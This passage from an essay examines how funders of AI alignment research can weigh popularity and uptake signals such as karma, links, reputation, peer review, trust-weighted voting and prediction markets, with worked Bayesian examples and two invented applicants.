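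*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' download counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but participants downloaded less music overall, and a song's popularity was less closely related to its appeal.

Such recoveries need people who ignore popularity. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a process in which many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number choose the best one. Those who choose the best option give others a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually become the most popular. If few people can evaluate a theory, there may not be enough independent judges to start this process.

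### When people also build on what they choose

Unlike people listening to songs, researchers who read a popular post may write the next one. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, studied this kind of process with 1,008 people who made small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to twelve recent images, chose one and changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 squares. The new image joined the collection for later participants. In half of the 128 collections, people could also see how many times others had built on each image.

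The researchers told participants to make images that later participants would choose. This gave the participants an incentive similar to that of a researcher who needs others to build on their work.

The researchers estimate that people chose an image for its popularity 26% of the time when they could see the counts and 5% of the time when they could not. Most of the difference came from seemingly random choices, which fell from 43% to 26%, while choices based on the image itself fell only from 49% to 45%. People apparently relied on the counts mainly when they had no strong preference. Readers choosing between two theories whose mathematics they can't follow are in much the same position.

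The counts also made the images in a collection less varied, and made participants somewhat less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. Other people rated the images as less creative for most of the experiment, although the difference shrank and may have reversed towards the end. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that popularity may eventually help by protecting good images from being lost.

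If this carries over to research, a popular framework will collect many small extensions, and some people who might have started a different framework will extend the popular one instead. A funder would then see one well-developed line of work and no alternatives to compare it with. But drawings of a few hundred squares are very different from alignment theory, and a researcher who spends a year on a project will presumably think harder about where to start.

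### How names and connections bring readers

Popularity can begin with luck, but a well-connected author needs less luck. A mentor may tell colleagues about a student's post and give it to the next group of students to read. People who follow a well-known co-author will open a paper because they recognise the name. An employer can announce the work, and colleagues who read the drafts may link to it later. All of this is legitimate, and some of it improves the work, since good readers catch mistakes.

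In the urn model, such help gives an author more links at the start. If an author with connections starts with three links and an author without them starts with one, the first finishes ahead seven times in eight, even if their posts are equally good. Tegan McCaslin had no organisation to give her this kind of help, and one grantmaker thought her reports were too little known.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists receive too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured this effect with a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42 citations. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and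 the team varied which author's name, if any, each researcher saw.

| Name shown | Accepted the invitation | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 38.5% | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 30.7% | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 28.5% | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The first column of percentages compares people who replied to an invitation with a name or without one. The other two compare reviewers who all received an anonymous invitation and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. The famous name therefore made more people agree to read the paper and, separately, made reviewers judge it more kindly. They even gave higher marks to its figures and tables.

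Reviewers who saw the lesser-known author's name, Inoua, in the invitation and still agreed to read the paper were milder than those who discovered it later. For them, the difference from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, the few people who open an unknown author's forum post may be unusually well disposed towards it.

The study used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so its percentages won't apply to two alignment researchers who differ only somewhat in reputation. The reviewers' job was to judge the manuscript they had been given, though it is reasonable to expect more from a Nobel laureate. If a funder already knows that an applicant has a strong reputation and then treats a warm reception as further evidence, the funder is partly counting the reputation twice.

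Other studies find similar effects of reputation in computer science. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a controlled experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, in which only some reviewers could see who had written the papers. According to *The present and future of peer review*, those reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by authors from top universities and companies. The same review reports that reviewers also tend to be kinder to authors who share their scientific lineage. This matters in a field where a few mentors have introduced many of the newcomers.

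Prestige doesn't always have such strong effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. People may care less about a university's reputation than about a person they have heard of. The effect may also have been weak because an abstract leaves less room for generous judgment than a full paper.

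Personal connections may matter for grants as well. According to *The cases for and against double-blind reviews*, Swedish medical researchers had a success rate about 15% higher when they had a personal affiliation with grant committee members. Connected applicants may also have been better researchers, so favouritism may not explain the whole difference. Alignment funders would find it hard to avoid such connections altogether, because safety researchers mostly co-author papers with one another.

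LessWrong could test the effect of names fairly easily. For the first day after an alignment post appears, it could hide the author's name from a random half of readers and compare how the two groups vote. Readers would recognise some authors from their style or subject, but if an unknown author's post got better votes from readers who couldn't see the name, that would be hard to explain except as an effect of the name.

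### Does the typical researcher decide what spreads?

Hiding names would not stop readers from recognising a familiar kind of argument. In a 2024 post, Wentworth offered a theory of whose approval matters most. He called it the "median researcher problem", and its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An idea spreads through a field when researchers repeat it, cite it or teach it to others.
2. Most of this spreading is the work of researchers of roughly typical ability, not of the best ones.
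3. Researchers spread work that looks good to them.
4. The best researchers can recognise some flaws that typical researchers can't.
5. Work with those flaws can therefore spread widely even though the best people in the field know better.

Wentworth gave the example of a field where most people understand statistics poorly. Its best researchers may see that a popular finding rests on bad statistics, but everyone else keeps repeating it. He offered some weak evidence, including that warnings about poor statistical practice long before psychology's replication failures had changed little. He said he believed the claim mostly because of how he had seen people react to research and decide whether to spread it.

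The second premise drew the clearest objection in LessWrong's annual review of the post. One reviewer thought the hypothesis was false and that roughly a fifth of the researchers probably have four fifths of the influence. The reviewer suggested measuring a researcher's influence by publications in leading journals or by how many of their former graduate students are in the field. By either measure, a few people would have far more influence than the typical researcher.

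The objection seems right about academic fields, and probably about alignment too. One mentor can teach an idea to dozens of newcomers, and one popular essayist can bring it to thousands of readers. But the objection doesn't restore confidence in uptake as evidence of progress. Someone can have many students because they are senior, charismatic or well funded. If a small group decides what spreads, twenty endorsements may reflect the opinions of only two people, and a funder needs to know whether that group judges well.

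Wentworth's defenders can partly answer that influential people still need an audience, so they may favour work that typical researchers can appreciate. A biomedical researcher objected that progress in that field depends on tools that produce crushingly obvious results, and that fine points of statistics matter little. A defender replied that the results presumably have to be that obvious to convince the typical researcher. If so, the influential minority is partly choosing ideas that would be popular anyway.

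Another commenter questioned Wentworth's unstated assumption that typical researchers can't recognise the best ones. In engineering they often can, because better engineers build things that visibly work better. The commenter accepted that the problem is harder to avoid in fields where people need to know how to do good research before they can recognise it. Conceptual alignment research fits that description well.

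Incentives are another possible explanation for the same failures. Another participant recalled a researcher who knew before the replication crisis that the work had weak foundations, but felt that this was how the game was played. Smarter researchers would not have helped much if their careers still depended on publishing such results.

Wentworth also argued that a small group of unusually capable people could outperform a whole field by being better at selecting ideas, and that LessWrong, his own community, looked like such a group. One reader replied that popularity in a small community should then depend on that community's typical member. Another assumed by default that any story in which the storyteller's own group is smarter than everyone else is self-serving.

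A defender of small communities argued that they can control who joins, and that a few leaders can make choices based on their own goals. The reader who had raised the first objection replied that social psychologists also control who enters their field, with poor results. Weighted voting on LessWrong doesn't settle the matter either, because it shifts influence from typical users to those with high karma, which users get by writing things that many other users like.

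### When recognised researchers define good research

Leaders who choose carefully could improve a field, but they could also cause it to settle on a mistaken idea of good work. One LessWrong commenter described how this might happen. If people can't assess alignment research directly, they may stop trying to do good research and instead try to do research that others recognise as good. Research then counts as good if high-status researchers think it is. Newcomers gain status by producing that kind of research and holding similar beliefs, and eventually the next newcomers seek their approval.

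No one in this loop has to be dishonest. New researchers naturally learn the subject by studying and copying admired work. This is just training if the work is good, but the loop would operate in the same way if the work were bad, provided that nothing outside the loop exposed the mistake.

The commenter was partly drawing on criticisms by Alex Turner, who had done well on the forums. Turner suspected that much alignment theorising was "philosophizing and vibing", and that people protected it from refutation by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning too young to have settled methods. He reported that several times he had persuaded someone of a claim, and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, but they still rejected the second. They may have been conforming, but they may also have been reasoning well, because someone who has strong reasons to reject a conclusion should become less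 sure of the premises, even if they can't immediately say which one is wrong.

A group can also win just by outnumbering its rivals. The economists Akerlof and Michaillat describe experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which entomologists put two species of flour beetle into jars with plenty of food and space. In some jars the fitter species died out, though the entomologists had expected it to win. Beetles eat eggs, including those of the other species, so a species that gained an early lead could keep its rival from recovering. In research, a school that supplies most of the referees could similarly hold back its rivals' students by giving them lukewarm references.

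Some people have proposed deliberately using the judgment of recognised researchers. In one funding discussion, a commenter suggested forecasting how much MIRI would like a piece of research five years later, and funding whatever scored above average. Another suggested prediction markets on whether Yudkowsky, Soares or Wentworth would approve of a proposal. The three would judge a random sample, and the markets would predict their judgment of far more proposals than they could read.

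This is attractive because, according to the second commenter, Yudkowsky has often complained that the field can't recognise research he considers good unless he looks at it personally. The same commenter expected researchers to start writing proposals to suit the judges, and seemed to regard this as an advantage. It would help if the judges are right about what alignment requires, but otherwise the markets would spread their mistake more efficiently. Others asked who "MIRI" would be now that most of its older staff had left, and pointed out that the three proposed judges spent little time assessing research.

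The commenter who described the loop wanted competitions in which assessors compare two anonymous proposals and ask which deals better with each possible safety problem. This would reduce the influence of authors' names, but a school of thought would still have influence through the assessors' own ideas about which safety problems are possible.

### In defence of insiders

Members of a school of thought may be the only people who can judge its work. Only someone who has learned infra-Bayesianism can check its theorems, and hardly anyone spends months learning a theory they consider worthless. A funder who discounted every opinion from people who like infra-Bayesianism might have no informed opinions left. Outsiders may be indifferent only because they stopped reading after the introduction.

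Shared assumptions can also be correct. Physicists who accept relativity approve of one another's papers more readily than a believer in the aether would, but that doesn't make their agreement less valuable. People may have joined a school of thought because its arguments convinced them, and then their approval partly reflects those arguments.

Insiders have strong reasons to look for errors too, because a mistake in a theory can ruin their own work. For example, the errors in the theory of natural abstractions were found by Wentworth and Lorell themselves, by other agent foundations researchers, and by critics who had worked through the proofs. All of them understood the work far better than a neutral outsider would have.

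The forums reward dissent as well as agreement. Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky was very popular, and the natural abstractions critique and Turner's attack on common assumptions about reward both did well in the annual review.

But Christiano and Turner were already well known in the community when they published those criticisms, and newcomers may have less freedom to disagree. One LessWrong author wrote a series of dialogues to explore doubts about the standard case for pessimism about alignment. In a self-review, the author said they gave the less pessimistic character a name that suggested a fool to show that they were only exploring ideas, not staking their reputation on "heresy". People did read and review the series. But the author evidently thought that defending the same view directly might hurt their reputation, and nobody can count the posts others decided not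 to write for this reason.

The case for relying on insiders is strongest on technical questions, because specialists are the best judges of whether a proof works. But an engineer who knows the AI systems people are building may be better able to judge whether the theorem is relevant to those systems than someone who has spent five years on the theorem. The engineer's career is also less likely to depend on the answer.

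### How grants turn uptake into more uptake

Grants can make popularity, networks and in-group approval reinforce one another. A popular post brings its author to a funder's attention, and the funder asks people it trusts about the author. Those people are likely to have read the post and may know the author. The grant then pays the author to write full time. More posts bring more readers and more links to the earlier work, so the author's record looks stronger when the grant comes up for renewal.

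Suppose two researchers write equally good posts, and each post attracts five links. One has a grant and publishes twelve posts in a year, while the other writes in the evenings and publishes four. The first researcher gets 60 new links and the second gets 20. A funder who compares the totals will conclude that the first researcher is three times as influential, although the difference comes entirely from the grant.

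Dividing by the number of posts would correct this comparison, but it would not account for the time a funded researcher has to answer comments, attend workshops and teach people who may later use the work. Some grants pay for this kind of influence directly, as when the LTFF supported an apprentice for Wentworth. An apprentice's follow-on posts would be real research, but they would also be uptake that the funder had paid for.

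The LTFF never mentions karma in its published reasons for grants, so popularity and funding probably reinforced each other there mainly through personal reputation. When someone's ideas spread, funders start to want that person's opinion. Wentworth's 2021 grant rested partly on other theorists' good opinion, and in the later discussion about prediction markets he was one of the three people whose approval would decide what to fund.

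This circle can be useful if the first grant went to the right person, because later grants give a good researcher more time, students and influence. But the same process can make a mistaken first grant look better every year. To measure how much of a grantee's uptake comes from the funding, someone would have to compare grantees with similar applicants whom the fund narrowly rejected, which requires access to the rejected applications.

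## How should a funder weigh a record of uptake?

Few funders can compare their grantees with the applicants they narrowly rejected, so most have to judge a record of uptake as it stands. The five signals are not separate pieces of evidence, so counting how many look good can overstate the evidence. A moderator's decision to feature a post may by itself lead to four good signals, because more people then read the post, and some of them vote for it, link to it, nominate it for the annual review and repeat its terms.

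### Signals that share a cause

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder believes that one in four of the agendas it considers is making progress, so the odds for a new one are 1 to 3. This agenda has high karma, a good result in the annual review, many links and a popular term. Each signal is twice as common among agendas that are making progress as among the rest, so any one of them alone would double the odds. If the four had nothing else in common, the funder could multiply:

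1/3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/3

That is a probability of 84%.

If shared visibility explains most of the signals, agendas that many people have seen will tend to have all four, whether or not they are making progress. Together the signals might then multiply the odds by 2.5 instead of 16, giving odds of 2.5 to 3, or about 45%. The first signal still doubles the odds, but the other three together raise them by only another quarter.

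The table applies both assumptions to 10,000 agendas. In every row, each signal occurs in 60% of the agendas that are making progress and 30% of the others.

| | Making progress, with all four signals | Not making progress, with all four signals | Chance that an agenda with all four is making progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 324 of 2,500 | 61 of 7,500 | 84% |
| Mostly shared visibility | 1,250 of 2,500 | 1,500 of 7,500 | 45% |

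A funder could find out which row is more realistic by counting how often the signals occur together. About one in ten agendas with high karma also has the other three signals in the first row, compared with nearly three in four in the second.

Across all subjects on LessWrong, high karma and a high place in the review seem strongly connected. The highest-karma posts of 2024 were dozens of times as likely as the rest to reach the review's top 50. If each signal were only twice as common in good work, and quality were their only common cause, those posts would be at most twice as likely as the rest to reach the top 50. So either both signals track quality far better than this example assumes, or they have other causes in common, such as the same voters.

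Treating the signals as independent also hurts obscure applicants. In this example, a missing signal multiplies the odds by 4/7, so four missing signals would cut the probability from 25% to about 3%. But all four might be missing only because hardly anyone had seen the work.

### Five corrections

A funder can remove some of the shared causes by choosing better comparisons. Comparing a post with others by the same author removes much of the effect of the author's name, because those posts reached many of the same followers. The funder can also compare it with posts on the same topic from about the same time, which had a similar pool of potential readers. The funder needs both comparisons, because a researcher whose posts are all excellent would look average next to their own work.

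The funder should next remove self-links, duplicates, digests and reading lists. This takes about an hour and often leaves few enough entries for someone to read them all.

Finding independent adopters takes longer, because a list of links doesn't show who taught whom. Two adopters who learned the idea from the same mentor provide little more evidence than one. The funder can email the people who used the idea and ask how they found it and whether they have worked with or studied under the author.

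Hostile reviews are useful when they identify a particular step in the argument. The funder can then read that step and the author's reply, or ask a specialist about one narrow question instead of a whole agenda. A lack of hostile reviews is hard to interpret, since it may only mean that nobody read the work closely.

Finally, the funder should ask what someone did with the idea, and whether their result would have to change if the idea were wrong.

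### Two invented applicants

Irene is well known on the forums. Tomas has published four posts, and none of the funder's advisers has heard of him. Both want a year's salary to continue their work.

| | Irene | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Karma of the main post | 310 | 28 |
| Typical karma of the author's other posts | 290 | 12 |
| Typical karma of posts on the same topic that year | 140 | 25 |
| Incoming links | 60 | 5 |
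| Links left after removing self-links, duplicates and lists | 18 | 4 |
| Independent adopters | 0 | 2 |

A score of 310 karma is typical for Irene's posts, so her following probably explains much of the gap between this post and others on its topic. Of the 18 remaining links to the post, eleven are from collaborators and former students, and the other seven each mention it in a single sentence. One hostile review points out that her main argument assumes an AI system's goals stay fixed during training, and she hasn't replied to it.

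Tomas proposed a definition of deception. A doctoral student who had never contacted him used it to predict which of several models would conceal an error, and the prediction could have failed. A philosopher who rejects most of Tomas's assumptions used the definition to show that two safety proposals were incompatible.

Both applicants start at 25%. The funder might decide that Irene's corrected record multiplies her odds by 1.5, which gives 33%. Either of Tomas's adopters alone might triple his odds, but both found the definition through the same newsletter, so the funder multiplies his odds by six instead of nine, which gives 67%. Another funder could reasonably choose other factors, but the factors would have to be quite different to put Irene ahead.

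Irene's lack of adopters also counts for more than it would for Tomas. If thousands of people opened her post and none used it in a new result, that is some evidence against it. Tomas may have had only a few dozen readers, and two of them used his work.

This doesn't settle either application. Both adopters could have inherited a mistake from Tomas's definition, and Irene's work may be better than anything people have done with it so far. The funder could make Tomas a small grant and pay a specialist to examine the assumption in Irene's argument. It would learn more from that than from refining the percentages.

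### When applicants know what counts

These estimates assume that Irene and Tomas weren't trying to improve their records to impress the funder. In 2026 a LessWrong user proposed an "Alignment Fellowship" that would have given researchers a strong reason to try. It would have supported about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked, much as the Thiel Fellowship supports young entrepreneurs.

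The proposer wanted a vote instead of a panel of grantmakers. Anyone could nominate anyone, including themselves. Each Alignment Forum member would have one vote, which they could delegate to someone else, and the three nominees with the most votes would win. The proposer hoped the crowd would find talent at least as well as grantmakers do, and in less time.

A commenter who had made many small grants to individuals liked the fellowship but objected that this method "replaces applications with promotion". Researchers with no chance of winning would still spend time campaigning or get drawn into other people's campaigns. The method also relies on forum members being good at predicting who will do good research, which is a different skill from doing it.

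The commenter expected the winners to suffer from "Goodhart's curse" too. If votes depend partly on merit and partly on luck, the people with the most votes will usually also have been lucky. Suppose luck and campaigning cause half of the variance in vote totals, and both merit and luck follow a bell curve. If a nominee gets 40 votes more than average, merit accounts for about 20 of those extra votes. If campaigning raises that share of the variance to three quarters, merit accounts for only about 10.

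Even this critic cited upvotes as evidence that a grant had worked. The critic had spent $12,000 on a mathematician who went on to discover "glitch tokens", strings of text that make language models behave erratically. The critic pointed out that the glitch token work was for a while the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum.

Someone else thought that the vote might work once, but that repeating it would damage discussion on LessWrong and attract people who only wanted to promote themselves. Even honest researchers would have a reason to choose popular subjects and avoid criticising voters. That could do more harm than fake votes, since researchers in this field have few ways to find mistakes other than criticising one another.

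Campaigning also weakens the signals. In the earlier example, 60% of agendas that were making progress had high karma, compared with 30% of the rest. If campaigning raised these figures to 70% and 60%, high karma would multiply the odds that an agenda is making progress by less than 1.2 instead of 2.

Some signals are harder to inflate than others. An author can spend an afternoon asking friends for votes or splitting an essay into ten posts that link to one another, but using someone else's definition in a real experiment takes months. Still, if a funder announced that two independent adopters were enough for a grant, some applicants would probably agree to adopt each other's ideas. The funder would be safer telling applicants that evaluators will read their work and ask what others did with it, without naming a target number.

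Another commenter suggested that the funder pick about ten knowledgeable people who think differently from one another and ask each to nominate one candidate per place, with brief reasons. The nominators' names would stay secret, even from each other, so nobody would know whom to court. The proposer replied that the funder would still have to choose the ten and make the final decision, which the proposer felt able to do only by a "vibe-check".

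### The Alignment Journal

A new academic journal could give funders written judgments from people paid to read the work closely. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. Its organisers want to make the best alignment research easier for outsiders, explicitly including funders, to recognise.

The Alignment Journal's scope suits conceptual work unusually well. Its editors say a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want counterexamples, refutations and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They will reject agenda and position essays without review unless these make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

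Accepted papers have to meet three criteria:

- Correctness: proofs must hold and arguments must be sound, and authors must give serious caveats a prominent place, such as the abstract.
- Insight: the paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems, though a good synthesis can qualify without strictly new results.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

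A karma score mixes all three. Value is the closest to uptake, since editors have to guess who will want the paper. Correctness is the hardest for a funder to infer from votes or links.

The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. When it published its plans, it expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale started at $100 plus $20 per page, doubled that for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week ahead of a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. On that scale, an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500.

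The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A funder could buy the same kind of reading directly. $3,000 would have been about 7% of an average LTFF grant.

The organisers list several risks of payment. Editors might pay their friends more generously, reviewers might suspect that favourable reviews earn more, and academics elsewhere might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some government employees and foreign students could not accept payment.

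Each published paper comes with a summary, which the organisers first called a "reviewer abstract", in which one reviewer explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who should read it. The organisers tried this at a 2025 conference, where reviews and summaries cost about $850 per paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the wording, though the organisers had worried there would be.

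These summaries should be much more useful to a funder than acceptance alone. But under the original plan, no summary is published if a paper is rejected, or if its authors can't accept the summary and withdraw the paper, as they may. So the harshest judgments will mostly stay private, and a funder would have to ask applicants for them.

AI tools may help check whether papers are correct. The Alignment Journal plans to give editors an AI report on errors they can check themselves, and to offer reviewers a second AI report after they have submitted their own reviews. It cites a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where organisers added an AI review to each of 22,977 submissions for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging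 novelty and significance.

Models have improved since then, and a funder could run this kind of check on every applicant's proofs for almost nothing. The check would not show whether a correct theorem is relevant to real AI systems.

The journal's editors are more varied than the people who vote on the forums, but the groups overlap. At least two of the eight senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, have Alignment Forum profiles, as do the advisers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Other senior editors include Andrew Saxe, who studies the theory of deep learning and the brain, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford engineering professor who also works at Google DeepMind. The organisers want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. Researchers can also nominate themselves to review a particular paper. This should attract reviewers who care about the paper, but many of them may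 belong to the author's school of thought.

The journal's funders also pay for alignment research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, covered the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the tactical fund has raised over $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, in areas that include technical alignment. The tactical fund is also a partner in the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Its manager is also a "speculation grantor" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to a profile on Manifund.

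If either fund treats acceptance by the new journal as a reason to renew a grant, it will be relying on a judgment it helped to pay for, though a new journal does need funding and its editors, not its funders, choose the papers. Once the journal has made enough decisions, the editors could publish separate acceptance rates for papers by these funds' grantees and papers by everyone else.

The Alignment Journal has no such record yet. In late October, it listed four papers under review and none published, and reviewers had taken three of the nine available places. The organisers hope to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which would be fast enough to inform a decision on renewing a one-year grant.

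### Votes weighted by trust

Funders could also make better use of the votes people already cast. In early 2023, volunteers presented a prototype called EigenKarma, which shows each user scores based on whom that user trusts, rather than one score for everyone. An upvote expresses a little trust in its recipient, and some of that trust passes to people the recipient has upvoted. Even a million fake votes would not change the scores seen by a user who doesn't trust the fake accounts.

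EigenTrust, a well-known method for this kind of calculation, works in rounds. Suppose a funder initially trusts only Ann. Ann has upvoted Ben and Cal equally, Ben has upvoted only Cal, and Cal has upvoted only Ann. In each round, half of each person's trust passes to the people they upvoted, and the other half returns to Ann. The scores settle at 62% for Ann, 23% for Cal and 15% for Ben. Cal scores higher than Ben because Cal receives trust from both Ann and Ben.

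A funder could start from a group of agent foundations researchers, see which applicants score well, and then repeat the calculation from a group that thinks agent foundations is a dead end. An applicant who scores well both times is unlikely to owe that support just to loyalty within one school. This seems to be the best use of such a system, because ordinary karma adds the two groups' votes together.

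One supporter suggested that a grantmaker should be suspicious of someone who had worked for two years if no trusted person had found the work useful. Tegan McCaslin, whose reports were little known, might have failed that test. Critics of EigenKarma raised the same problem about newcomers, whose work can't reach anyone until somebody trusts them. These critics also worried about groupthink.

Privacy is another difficulty. In the prototype, someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted, so one developer expected the network to leave out negative votes. Without them, it could not record that a respected specialist had read an applicant's work and thought it was wrong.

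A commenter on the fellowship proposal suggested asking people directly instead of counting their upvotes. Participants would rate one another's taste in research agendas, and estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2200 if an agenda continued, divided by the risk if it stopped. An answer of 0.99 would mean the agenda removes 1% of the risk. Unlike upvotes, these estimates would at least be about progress. But nobody will know the right answers in time to learn whose estimates to trust, and participants who wanted grants could trade high ratings.

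Lightcone Commons, the funding platform run by LessWrong's operators, invites funders to rely on evaluators with strong track records. But in conceptual research, a track record can show that an evaluator backed work that later became popular, and it can hardly ever show that the work solved the problem.

### Betting on expert verdicts

In the prediction markets that commenters suggested for alignment funding, traders would forecast a busy expert's verdicts on proposals, and the funder would pay for the proposals with the highest prices. Bets would settle on the proposals the expert later judged, and traders would get their money back on the rest. Even if the expert reads only 20 of 400 proposals, traders have a reason to price all 400 carefully, because they don't know in advance which 20 will be read.

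If each verdict took a year, the traders' money would be tied up until then and their forecasts would improve slowly. One sceptic doubted that a public market would add much to what experienced grantmakers already know, and suggested that grantmakers make the forecasts themselves. They could practise on finished research to learn quickly how accurate they are.

Even accurate forecasts would reproduce the chosen experts' mistakes. A funder could run separate markets for experts who disagree with one another and support some proposals that only one of them would like, but it would then have to decide whose disagreement deserves funding.

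LessWrong already displays market forecasts of its annual review. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) explains why Evan Hubinger, who thought current systems were pretty well aligned, still worried about future ones. A copy of the page shows 416 karma and a 25% chance of placing in the top fifty for 2025. That is far better than an average post's chance, but the traders could see the karma when they bet. A funder who counted the forecast and the karma as two signals would be counting some of the same votes twice.

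Traders could bet on other events instead, such as whether anyone will publish a counterexample to an applicant's main theorem within two years, or whether a researcher from another school will use the applicant's definition in a new result. These outcomes depend less on any one expert's approval. But they would be known too late to inform the renewal of a one-year grant, so the funder would have to decide from the market price alone.
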